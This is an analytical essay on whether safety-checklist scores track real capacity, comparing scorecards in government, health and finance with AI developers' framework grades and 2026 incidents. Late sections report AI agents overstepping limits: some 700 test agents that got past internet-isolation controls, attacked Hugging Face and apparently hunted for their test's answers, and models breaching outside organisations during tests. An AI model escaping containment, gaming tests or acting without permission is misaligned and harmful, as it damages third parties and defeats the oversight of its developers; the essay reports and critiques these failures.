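Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₂₂ is how fast unmeasured work becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much extra measured work adds to the burden of doing a little more unmeasured work. Suppose the measured task is paperwork, the unmeasured task is reviewing models, and an extra unit of review is worth three times as much as an extra unit of paperwork (B₁ = 1, B₂ = 3). If the two tasks compete for time and C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 0.5, the expression equals −0.5, and the employer should discourage paperwork even though it has some value. If paperwork makes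 review easier and the ratio is −0.5, the expression equals 2.5, and the employer should reward paperwork more than it would if the tasks did not affect each other.

Both cases are plausible in a safety team. An analyst who is preparing a risk report for publication isn't reading test results, but an analyst who writes a test plan in advance may be able to judge the results more quickly. In the hypothetical company, each launch now gets about 26 weeks of a reviewer's time. If the seven new checklist items each add a week of paperwork per launch, 19 weeks are left for the review itself. With the old staffing, the same paperwork would have taken seven weeks out of 130.

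Holmstrom and Milgrom advise giving measurable tasks to one worker and unmeasurable ones to another. A developer could have policy staff write the framework while engineers do the reviews. This protects the engineers' time, but managers who want a better grade can still hire another policy writer instead of another engineer. How far they would go for a grade is unclear, because scorers don't pay developers and the evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is mostly about pay and employment in ordinary businesses, such as electronics sales and fast food.

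Growing workload caused most of the decline in capacity at the hypothetical company, and an assessor who asks only whether a review procedure exists would miss it. *Capability Traps?* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010), a paper on why some governments stay bad at carrying out their own policies, describes a related problem called premature load bearing. An organisation takes on tasks beyond its ability and loses some of the ability it had, much as scaffolding that looks like a bridge collapses when someone drives a truck over it.

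In their account, the load depends on both the number of tasks and how far the rules require staff to act against their own interests. A customs officer is under more strain when tariffs are high, because importers will pay larger bribes to avoid them. A reviewer at an AI developer is probably under more strain when a hundred colleagues are waiting for a launch. Pritchett and colleagues conjecture that compliance can collapse suddenly, because each person's willingness to follow the rules depends on what the people around them do. This may not hold in a private company with well-paid staff.

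They also say that when an organisation fails under load, its leaders often adopt a better policy or train the staff, neither of which reduces the load. Both would probably earn marks on a checklist. Asking the organisation to do less might work, but reformers find this unattractive, and a checklist can make it more so. If the hypothetical company launched fewer products, its score would stay the same. If it cut its 15 documented procedures to the 10 that its reviewers had time to do properly, its score would fall from 75% to 50%.

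Finally, the checklist can change while the company stays the same. If assessors replaced the five items that the company lacks with five that it already documents, its score would rise from 75% to 100%. Assessors are more likely to make a list harder, because a list that everyone passes is of little use, and then a company that has improved can appear to get worse. They can avoid both errors by rescoring the old evidence under the new criteria or by reporting the unchanged items separately. If they leave the list alone, companies may eventually reach 100% and can stay there even as they lose reviewers. Developers are still far from the maximum on SaferAI's list, though some are close on individual criteria.

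### Decoupling, mimicry and the laws of Goodhart and Campbell

Researchers distinguish several kinds of gap between what an organisation presents and what it does. One is decoupling, a lasting separation between formal policies and daily work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often adopt offices, programmes and rules because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. But general rules often fit particular cases badly. An organisation that refused to adopt the rules or admitted that they don't fit would lose support, so it keeps them and leaves staff to sort out the work informally. Its goals become vague, data on its results become scarce, and inspections become a formality. Outsiders often go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is easier than inspecting the work.

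Meyer and Rowan expected this mostly in organisations whose results are hard to judge, such as schools and research units. Preventing a catastrophe is an extreme case because success means nothing happens.

Decoupled work can still be good. Experienced reviewers might ignore the official form, phone the engineers and find the dangerous flaw anyway. Isomorphic mimicry is more worrying because an organisation adopts the outward forms of a capable one without gaining its ability to perform. *Building State Capability* (2017), a later book by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, compares this to the scarlet kingsnake, which has the coloured bands of the deadly coral snake but no venom.

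The word "isomorphic" reflects work by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983), who asked why organisations in the same field become similar. They identified three pressures, which AI developers also face. Outsiders can force a form on an organisation, professionals can recommend it as best practice, or the organisation can copy others. A developer might publish a framework because a law requires it, because safety researchers recommend it or because a rival has one, and it can satisfy any of these pressures with a control that does not work.

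According to *Building State Capability*, organisations benefit from mimicry when their system is closed to new organisations and ideas, or when changes are judged by whether they fit an accepted agenda instead of whether they work. The AI industry is open to new companies, and customers can leave a developer whose models perform badly. But customers can't easily tell whether a control against catastrophic misuse works, so competition does much less to expose weak controls than to expose poorly performing models.

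Goodhart's law is the observation, made by the British economist Charles Goodhart in the 1970s, that a statistical regularity in economic data tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. Suppose that, before anyone graded safety frameworks, companies with large safety teams wrote most of the detailed ones. Detail would then have been a fair guide to team size. Once graders reward detail, companies with small teams write detailed frameworks too, and detail no longer indicates team size. This can happen even if every framework is accurate and no company's reviews get worse.

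In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Police officers whose chiefs are judged on crime figures may record serious crimes as minor ones. A developer could label a new model as an update to escape the review rule, and the model would then get less scrutiny than it would have without the scorecard. The pressure should be stronger when a score affects fines or contracts than when it only appears in the news.

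Abolishing scorecards would remove the graders' part in the problems that Goodhart and Campbell described, but decoupling and mimicry would largely remain, because companies would still want to look responsible to regulators, customers and potential hires. The hypothetical company's numbers fit any of the four ideas. To tell which apply, someone would have to watch the reviewers work and check whether they still catch problems and whether the wish for a better score has changed what they do.

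### The case for writing the rules first

Documenting a control before there are enough staff to carry it out can also be a first step toward hiring them. A company has to create the post of risk officer before it can fill it, and a manager who wants ten more analysts has a better chance once the board has approved a policy that needs them. Whoever becomes risk officer then has a personal interest in a bigger budget. On this view, the hypothetical company's 15 documented items are partly a list of work it has committed to staffing, and it would be normal for capacity to lag behind the score for a while.

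Meyer and Rowan give this view some support. They thought that public displays of commitment had practical effects, because people who commit themselves to the official picture also work behind the scenes to make things run. They wrote that decoupled structures can make an organisation less effective, but might also make it more effective in the long run by binding people to act in good faith. They did not say which effect is larger.

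Written rules also help staff who have little power, but only if the rules are specific. A reviewer who wants to delay a launch can point to the rule instead of asking a director to trust her judgement. If the director overrules her, he is breaking company policy, and she can report that to the board or a regulator. This helps even if she is the only reviewer left.

Outsiders can also notice when a company weakens a published commitment, which is one of the SaferAI assessors' arguments for scoring. This gives even people who think a company's rules are hollow a reason to want them published. But outsiders can only detect changes to the text this way, and the hypothetical company cut ten reviewers and more than tripled its launches without removing anything from its published rules.

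In some cases, adopting the form of a control provides most of its function. Pritchett and colleagues give the example of hand-washing, which can reduce infection even if people don't know why. Similarly, a lock that keeps a model out of use until someone has filed the test results works whether or not the engineer who set it up understands the danger. But it doesn't ensure that the tests were hard enough, which takes a person with skill and time.

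*Building State Capability* is much less hopeful about starting with the form. It argues that organisations build capability by solving problems, and that lasting structures come out of those successes. "Fake it until you make it" may work for a while for individuals doing certain tasks, it says, but is far from a viable strategy for an organisation whose work is complex and contentious. This claim appears in a footnote that cites no study, and Meyer and Rowan's suggestion about long-run effectiveness is also untested. Neither source shows how often organisations that write rules first later add the staff to carry them out.

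Writing the rules first seems most likely to work when something forces the company to staff them, such as a budget attached to the policy, an officer with enough power to demand analysts, or an outsider who will check. Otherwise, a company under commercial pressure can easily write the policy and never hire the people to carry it out.

### Telling mimicry from early reform

Mimicry and early reform can look identical on any one date, with plenty of documents and too few people, so it takes at least two dates to tell them apart. Suppose that a year later the hypothetical company still documents 15 items, for a score of 75%, but has 60 reviewers for its 40 launches. It now has 1.5 reviewers per launch, three times as many as before, which looks like reform. If it instead documents 18 items and has 18 reviewers for 45 launches, its score has risen to 90% while its reviewers per launch have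 fallen to 0.4, and mimicry becomes the better explanation.

Staffing is still only an input, and a company can hire people and then ignore them. *Building State Capability* describes a chain from inputs and activities to outputs and outcomes, and recommends judging a change by its outcomes. Catastrophic outcomes are hopefully too rare to count, so the nearest usable measure is an output, such as a launch that reviewers delayed, altered or refused because of a problem they had found. If reviewers changed nothing in 40 launches, either all 40 were sound before review or the reviews were not very effective. A company could stage one refusal for show, so the reasons for the changes matter as well as their number.

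A developer that counts its own reviewers per launch and reports a poor figure also gives some evidence of reform, even if it scores below a rival that reports no figure. Managers who are trying to build capacity need to know where it falls short, but they would be better off not finding out if they depended on appearances.

An observer can learn most about a company's review process when the company is busiest. Pritchett and colleagues compare fragile organisations to an army that looks good on the parade ground but collapses under modest stress in battle. Even a weak review team may do a thorough job in a month with one launch. In a month with six, an observer can check whether reviewers still get the time and raw data that the policy promises for each launch, and whether any launch date moves because a review is unfinished.

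## What happened when checklists were compared with performance in other fields

Researchers in government, health care and corporate finance have compared institutional scores with performance, and many found that a high score was a poor guide to performance. Most studies looked at a single point in time, or at one score and the results that followed. Such studies can show that an organisation's rules are better than its practice. Hardly any researchers have tracked both a score and capacity over time, so there is little direct evidence of one rising while the other fell.

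### Laws and practice in government

*Building State Capability* describes an experiment in which researchers sent ten deliberately misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries. Nearly every country has signed a postal convention that requires undeliverable letters to be returned to the sending country within thirty days. Norway returned all ten letters, while 25 countries had returned none after ninety days. The average ranged from about one letter in the poorest quarter of countries to six in the richest. *Building State Capability* acknowledges that the post is not a very important function of government, and some countries may not care about foreigners' misaddressed letters. But a checklist that asked whether each country had the right policy would have given nearly all of them the same mark.

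Global Integrity (2011), a non-profit that assesses countries' safeguards against corruption, scores laws and practice separately. It gave Uganda 98 out of 100 for its laws and 51 for putting them into practice. The overall score of 72 was labelled "moderate", which doesn't accurately describe either the laws or the practice.

Uganda's laws had scored 99.6 in an earlier assessment, the best result Global Integrity had seen. Norah Mallaney, writing for the organisation, said that Uganda's implementation gap was the largest it had found. One of her examples is the rule requiring political parties and elected officials to disclose their assets. Officials typically do not collect the disclosures and rarely scrutinise them, and the election commission lacks the power to pursue the governing party.

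The main objection to this comparison is that the two scores measure different things. An assessor can answer many of the legal questions, such as whether citizens have a right to form anti-corruption groups, by reading the constitution. A country can therefore score close to 100 on law, but hardly any country could on practice, so some gap is normal. But Uganda's practice score was also below the global median, which the difference in scales cannot explain. A more serious limitation is that both scores come from the same scorecard. The practice score is an assessor's mark, and nobody has compared it with a count of bribes or prosecutions.

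More recent evidence from Uganda is consistent with this. Akankwatsa (2026), in *East Africa's accountability problem*, reports that only 25% of requests for public information received any response between 2018 and 2025, despite the country's transparency law. Transparency International's *GDI 2025 Uganda Country Brief* (2026) reports that parliamentary committees are active and have strong formal powers over defence, but that extensive secrecy limits their work. This evidence does not show that Uganda's capacity fell while its score rose. Its legal score had almost no room to rise, and *Building State Capability* estimates that its capacity improved very slightly between 1996 and 2012, at a rate that would take about 6,000 years to reach strong capacity.

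A larger comparison comes from public finance. PEFA (Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability) is a checklist for grading how a government plans, spends and accounts for its money. In *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?*, Andrews (2010) converted the grades of 31 African governments to numbers, from 4 for an A to 1 for a D. Three people then independently sorted 64 of the checklist's items into law or process, if a government could get a C with little action, and practice, if a C required it to do something.

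A government can get a C for having a rudimentary budget calendar, even if it runs well behind the calendar every year. To get a C for strategic budgeting, it has to produce forecasts covering at least two years. The 26 items on law and process averaged 2.33, and the 38 on practice averaged 1.91. On a typical practice item, 13.5 of the 31 governments got a D, about twice as many as on a typical item on law or process.

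The difference is statistically solid but amounts to less than half a grade. Some of it may come from how the items were sorted, because an item that requires action for a C is harder than one that doesn't. The grades are also imperfect. Andrews and his readers changed 97 that did not match the written evidence. Norway, which had assessed itself on the same checklist, defended the practices behind some of its Cs and Ds, including those on internal audit, as suited to Norwegian conditions. A low grade can therefore come from a reasonable choice to do things differently.

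Another objection is that new laws need time to take effect. According to Andrews's *A Stock-Take on African PFM* (2010), the assessments in the study date from before mid-2008, and many of the reforms were recent. Andrews replied that time helps only if governments use it well, and listed obstacles that waiting would not remove, such as missing regulations and a lack of political will. *Proposals for PEFA reform* (Fellows and Leonardo, 2015) offers some support for his scepticism, reporting that in the writers' experience, numerous African governments that scored very low in their first assessments still scored low on many of the same indicators up to nine years later. But this is two practitioners' observation of governments that started badly and whose scores stayed low, so it is not evidence that scores rose elsewhere without any real improvement.

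### Official rules and what firms reported

The World Bank's Doing Business reports scored countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a private firm. For each country, one to four lawyers or accountants estimated how long a standard firm in the largest city would need to comply with the rules as written. In its Enterprise Surveys, the Bank asked firms how long the same procedures had actually taken. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the two sources on operating licences, construction permits and imports. They concluded that the Doing Business times did not summarise firms' experience "even modestly well".

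An earlier version of the work, *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (2010), compares official times for construction permits with the times firms reported in more than 100 countries. The median official time was 210 days, but firms reported an average of 59. The rules also affected firms very unequally. Official times ranged from 77 to 601 days across countries. Going from the shortest to the longest added only 2.7 days to the reported time for a fast firm (the 25th percentile in its country), but 130 days for a slow one (the 90th).

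Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019), in *Doing business in a deals world*, use the word "deals" to describe how practice differs from the official rules. The outcome of a deal depends on a firm's connections, bribes or hired fixers as well as on the rules. In India in 2014, a construction permit officially took about 180 days. Firms reported an average of 33 days, with answers ranging from one day to a year.

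The comparison is inexact because the official estimate assumes a standard firm in one city, while the survey covers many kinds of buildings in many places. The survey also has no waiting times from firms that gave up on getting a permit, so it probably underestimates how long the process took. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of about 150 days.

Fast approval is also hard to interpret. Kar and colleagues found that a high proportion of permits were granted within 15 days in both Malaysia, which has a capable government, and Sudan, which does not. An office can approve applications within a week because its staff are good or because nobody reads the applications. Judging an AI developer's model reviews by how long they took would raise the same problem.

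### Scores followed over time

*Building State Capability* provides the broadest evidence that government capability can fall during decades of reform. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock combined three existing ratings of how well governments carry out policy into a scale from 0 (roughly Somalia) to 10 (roughly Singapore). They had current levels for 102 developing countries and could follow two of the three ratings back to 1996. By 2012, capability had fallen in 70 of the 102 countries, including 36 of the 49 with weak or very weak governments, as well as China and India.

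Donors and governments spent between $40 billion and $50 billion on building government capability during the 1980s. In 1996, an assessment for the World Bank's African governors concluded that most African countries had more capacity at independence than they did in 1996.

The count of 70 countries includes 40 where the decline was slower than 0.05 points a year, or less than 0.8 points over 16 years on the ten-point scale. One of the two ratings is rescaled every year, so a country can fall on it because others improved faster. The average on that rating hardly moved, while the average on the other fell by about 0.046 points a year, so much of the overall decline comes from a single source. Both ratings also come from outside organisations and share some of the weaknesses of the scores they might be used to test.

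Even if the estimates are right, they show only that capacity fell in countries that were adopting modern laws and institutions. The book does not report a rising checklist score for each of these countries, so it would be wrong to cite all 70 as cases where a score rose while capacity fell.

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett come closer, because they could track both official times and the times firms reported in countries surveyed more than once. They found little association between changes in the two: when a country improved its score by cutting its official times, the times firms reported were as likely to rise as to fall. A better score was therefore almost no guide to whether firms' experience had improved. However, a longer wait does not prove that an office lost capacity, because the office may have started reviewing applications more carefully.

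Some of the movement in the scores came from changes in how they were calculated. India rose from 130th to 100th in the Doing Business ranking between 2016 and 2017, but Kar and colleagues note that the rise was much smaller under a consistent method.

The clearest case is a small one, in which researchers worked with a charity in India to improve the attendance of nurse-midwives at local clinics, where staff were absent about 45% of the time. They introduced machines to record attendance and threatened pay cuts for nurses who were present less than half the time. The charity made spot checks to see who was there. After 18 months, recorded absence had fallen in the clinics with the new system compared with the others, but so had actual presence. Both could fall because there had been a sharp rise in a third category, "exempted from duty", which covered nurses who were away but did not count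 as absent.

The trial, reported in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, had a comparison group and an independent count of who was in the clinic. In terms of the last section's formula, the record improved while the hours available for the work fell. But the record was a single indicator, not a checklist, and *Building State Capability*, which recounts the trial, says only that the programme "if anything" increased real absence.

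Repeating an assessment does not help much if the assessor relies on the same paperwork each time. The World Bank rated a community development project in Kenya "Satisfactory" from 2003 until 2010. A forensic audit of seven districts then classed 84% of the spending on the community part of the project as "suspected fraudulent or questionable". Project staff had fabricated records of villagers' participation. The unchanged rating does not show whether the project got worse or had these problems from the start.

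### Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, rated 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The COVID-19 pandemic tested its scores within months. The United States had ranked first, with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second, but both went on to report far more COVID-19 deaths per head than many lower-ranked countries.

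Early studies found that this was part of a wider pattern. Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared wealthy countries' scores on the index with their pandemic performance and concluded, in the words of their title, that "the Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses". Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking pandemic preparation*, found that countries with higher scores reported a greater burden of COVID-19, the opposite of what the index should predict.

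Reported deaths are a poor measure of performance, however, because a well-prepared country is better at counting them. Suppose a prepared country has 1,000 deaths and records 900, while an unprepared country of the same size has 2,000 and records 500. The prepared country has half as many deaths but records almost twice as many. Age also distorts the comparison, because COVID-19 was much more dangerous to old people and the countries that score well on the index tend to have older populations.

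Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, tried to correct for both problems. They used estimates of excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected in normal times, which do not depend on a doctor recording COVID-19 as the cause. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the same rate as in a reference country. A country with 12,000 excess deaths, compared with 10,000 at the reference rates, gets a ratio of 1.2. A younger country with 6,000 excess deaths, compared with 3,000 at those rates, gets a ratio of 2, so it did worse despite having half as many excess deaths.

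On this measure, countries with higher index scores had lower death ratios after adjustment for income. The association disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths. Some of the researchers had helped develop the index.

By contrast, another large study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. It covered 177 countries and also adjusted for age and other factors. Trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

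The reversed result in the early studies was probably an artefact of how countries counted deaths. Whether good scores went with fewer deaths is less certain and depends on which estimates of excess deaths one believes. Because these studies compare one score per country with later outcomes, they cannot show whether any country improved its score while its health services deteriorated.

### Hospital accreditation

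An accreditor visits a hospital and inspects it against written standards, so accreditation should be a stronger test than a reading of the hospital's policies. American hospitals can either pay a private accreditor, most often the Joint Commission, or be inspected by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., *BMJ*, 2018) compared the two groups of hospitals, using the records of more than four million patients aged 65 and over treated at 4,400 hospitals between 2014 and 2017.

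Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission to an accredited hospital, compared with 10.6% at hospitals that a state agency had inspected. The difference was not statistically significant by the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The death rate for surgery was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals had fewer medical patients return within 30 days (22.4% against 23.2%), a small but statistically significant difference. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those that used other private accreditors.

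Hospitals were not randomly assigned to the groups, and accredited hospitals differ from the others in size and location. More importantly, the comparison hospitals had been inspected by the state, so the study shows that private accreditation added little to state inspection, not that patients would be equally safe in hospitals that nobody inspected.

A study described in *Building State Capability* suggests why doctors' credentials can be a weak guide to the care they give. Researchers sent people posing as patients to the same doctors at their public clinics and at their private practices. The doctors completed 27% of the recommended steps for the patient's condition in their private practices but less than 3% in the public clinics, even though their qualifications were the same in both settings.

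### Governance ratings of companies

Commercial firms sell ratings of how well companies are governed, which investors use to judge the risk of scandal or poor management. The ratings draw on public facts such as directors' independence and takeover defences, so their method resembles that of scorecards that rate AI developers. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) tested whether several of the best-known ratings, including those of RiskMetrics, GovernanceMetrics International and The Corporate Library, predicted what later happened to American companies. The outcomes included corrections to published accounts, shareholder lawsuits, profits and share returns.

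The ratings predicted these outcomes far less strongly than their sellers claimed. RiskMetrics also advises shareholders on how to vote, but its ratings had little or no relation to its recommendations. Presumably its advisers found the ratings of little use when they looked closely at a particular proposal.

A defender of the ratings could argue that serious failures are uncommon, so a few years of data may miss a real but modest effect. A poor rating might also lead a company to improve its governance and avoid the failure the rating predicted. Both are possible, but they would also make it very hard to show that a rating works. The study tested the ratings' predictive power, not the companies' capacity to control themselves, so it too leaves open whether that capacity was declining at companies with rising ratings.

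### When scores did predict performance

Official rules were a better guide to practice in countries whose governments could enforce them. Kar and colleagues found that the link between rules and firms' experience weakened as a state's capability fell. Where capability was very low and the rules were strict, the link reversed, and stricter rules went with less compliance. Similarly, *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found that among African firms the gap between rules and practice grew with the burden of the rules, and that firms saw more consistent enforcement where institutions were stronger. This makes it hard to use a score to learn about capacity, because one would need to know the capacity first to decide how far to trust the score.

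In Andrews's data, governments with better scores for their procedures had better budget outcomes. The same assessors graded both, and the best performers tended to have growing economies and stable politics, so the procedures may not explain all of the difference. Scores were also lower for outcomes that required more people to cooperate. Governments averaged 3.03 for collecting about as much revenue as they had forecast and 2.8 for keeping total spending close to the budget, both of which central finance offices can largely control. They averaged only 1.8 for spending the money on its budgeted purposes, which depends on every ministry. By the same reasoning, a document should be a better guide to a control that one team at an AI developer operates than to a rule that every product team has to follow.

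Who controlled the record also mattered. The charity that worked with the nurses had earlier run a trial in its own schools, where date-stamped cameras recorded whether teachers turned up. Teacher attendance and children's learning both improved. At the clinics, a nurse could be away with an exemption and the record would still look good. Similarly, factories in Gujarat could report favorable pollution figures while they chose and paid their own auditors.

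Outcomes can improve even when a control fails. When the Indian state of Karnataka installed fingerprint-style attendance machines in its health centres, doctors' attendance did not change, and the state never used the data to discipline anyone. Birth outcomes in those areas still improved, because patients had come to think less of the health centres and went to larger hospitals, where the care was better.

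## AI developers' scores compared with their conduct

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the latest grades in its AI Safety Index. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have the four highest scores. In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Models from Google and Meta also took unauthorised actions in 2026. This association between high scores and bad conduct could appear even if the four companies had the best controls, because they also run the most capable models and tell the public more about them.

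### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

Seven experts graded six companies for the Institute in 2024, and six experts graded seven companies in summer 2025. Anthropic has come first in every edition, with a C in 2024 and a C+ in the three since. OpenAI rose from a D+ to a C and then a C+, before falling to a C in 2026. Meta got an F in 2024, a D in both 2025 editions and a D+ in 2026.

The last two editions are the easiest to compare because they share 35 indicators. The table shows the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both.

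| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Safety Frameworks grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ to B- | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C+ both times | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C+ to C | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ to C- | Only in 2026 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D- both times | Both times |
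| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | F to D- | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | D+ to D | Only in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F both times | Neither time |

The changes in the top companies' scores are too small to mean anything. Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01, the same drop that would result if one of five experts grading a domain lowered one grade by one step. The panel also changed after the winter edition, when two of the eight experts left and one joined. Because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot recalculate the scores using only the six experts who served both times.

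Seven of the eight companies scored lower in 2026, and the average for all eight fell by 0.16 points. Conduct may have worsened across the industry, or the new panel may have graded more strictly. The Institute added two indicators in 2026, both in Current Harms, so grades in that domain are harder to compare across years than grades in the others.

Anthropic's total also stayed steady, although its grades rose in four domains and fell in two. The largest drop was in Risk Assessment, from a B to a C+, and OpenAI had the same drop in that domain. Neither company's total reflects these changes.

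Meta's and xAI's total scores changed enough to need an explanation, and part of it is whether they answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Meta answered for the first time in two editions, and its Information Sharing grade rose from a D- to a D+. xAI stopped answering, and its grade in that domain fell from a C to a D. If the Institute rounds down when it converts scores to letters, as it appears to, that fall accounts for between 0.12 and 0.22 of the 0.52 points xAI lost overall. Replying to the survey is only one of the domain's ten indicators, so it probably explains just part of these grade changes. The Institute also reports more substantial changes, including that Meta ran more internal and external evaluations of its models, while xAI had no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

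### The incidents of 2026

The incident that attracted the most attention took place in July, when OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to their test.

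Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to the outlet's earlier report that the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic came from one testing firm, Irregular. If so, the incidents partly test how well each company checked the same supplier's work, and they are not three independent tests of the companies' controls.

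The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the graders could not have taken the attack into account. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened before the cutoff, but the public did not hear of them for another eight weeks. The graders therefore had no public account of them, whether or not Anthropic had noticed them by June. They raised Anthropic's grade for Current Harms from C+ to B-, the highest of the nine companies.

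After Alibaba Cloud disclosed that an agent had acted without permission, the panel considered the case under the new indicator on incidents and credited the company for having "properly addressed it". The indicator covers the right subject, but a company with no incidents looks the same on it as one that has kept its incidents quiet or failed to notice them. A developer that discloses a failure just before the evidence cutoff also risks a worse grade than one that waits until just after it. The index partly offsets this by giving credit, under another indicator, for reporting serious incidents to governments.

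Scorers could be missing many incidents. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Only Xinhua reports the figure of 27. If both numbers are right, someone relying on public information would have known of at most a third of the incidents. The reported figures are undated, so it is unclear how many incidents happened before the index's evidence cutoff. It is also unclear how serious they were, and a company might reasonably choose not to disclose a small lapse inside its own network.

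### Whether the scores failed

It is tempting to conclude that the index failed, since its four best companies all had incidents. The number of incidents that the public knows about is a poor guide to the quality of a company's controls, however. It is roughly

K = N × p × d × r

where N is the number of times the company runs an agent, p is the chance that a run leads to a serious unauthorised action, d is the share of those actions that anyone detects, and r is the share of detected actions that become public.

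Suppose one company runs agents a million times a year and one run in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, causing ten incidents. If the company detects eight and discloses half of those, the public hears of four. A second company runs agents 50,000 times a year and one run in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, causing five incidents. It detects two and discloses one. The second company appears to have the better record, even though its agents are ten times as likely to go seriously wrong on any given run. Reported COVID-19 deaths misled early researchers in the same way.

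The example leaves out capability, which has an effect in the same direction. Mistral came last in the index, and a clean record for Mistral might only mean that its models are less able to cause this kind of trouble.

Better detection does not explain OpenAI's case, though, because the company did not discover the failure through its own monitoring. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face, the victim, told it about the attack.

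The Institute describes the index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI, and does not claim that it predicts incidents. Nine companies and a few months of incidents are far too little data to test whether it does, especially if several of the incidents have a supplier in common. A fair test would compare the number of incidents per run among companies with similarly capable models, but no company publishes that figure.

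Parts of the index also look better since the summer. No company got more than a D+ for Existential Safety, the domain that includes the monitoring and control of misaligned models during internal use. Those grades were a clear warning that the leading companies might not be able to keep control of their own agents, though the overall grades were not.

A more serious criticism is that none of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about how securely a company isolates its tests. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers often use a version without its usual safeguards and push it as hard as they can. The panel gave the leading companies credit for this, and it is good practice, because testing a model that refuses to hack reveals little about whether it can. But it also means running the most dangerous version of a model, often with tools and sometimes in large numbers. A developer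 can therefore earn marks for testing harder even if its containment has not kept up, and the summer's incidents happened during tests. An indicator on isolation would have been easy to add, but it might not have exposed the weakness, since a company's description of its test environment might have earned full marks until the agents escaped.

### Commitments that companies weakened or broke

Scorecards should work best on published promises, because a scorer can compare the old text with the new. SaferAI did this for two companies that revised their frameworks during its study, and Stelling and colleagues list the changes that lowered the companies' scores.

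In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. The August version dropped that commitment and said only that the company "may" give outside testers and government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It also replaced xAI's promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies with a statement that the company "may" do so. SaferAI therefore lowered xAI's marks on five criteria, including external audit and escalation procedures.

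Google DeepMind removed detail from its framework. One threshold used to cover a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers to acceleration "from historical rates", which gives an outsider much less to check. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils that had a role in decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". The new version lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with what competitors have already released. SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's marks for thresholds, risk tolerance, monitoring and advisory bodies.

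These changes showed up in the scores for individual criteria, but they would be hard to notice in the overall score. If xAI lost 25 percentage points on each of five criteria of average weight, its overall score would fall by about two points. A company can offset that drop by adding detail elsewhere in the document. Google DeepMind's framework also gained sections on manipulation and misalignment, which the Institute listed as progress.

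Stelling and colleagues point out that neither company explained its changes well enough for an outsider to tell whether they reflected learning or backsliding. Internal practices may also have stayed the same, since a lawyer could have changed "will" to "may" while the testers carried on as before.

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world may become less safe if a careful company stops while less careful ones continue. The previous version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals had passed the same danger level without equivalent protection, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed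 the US government to regulate.

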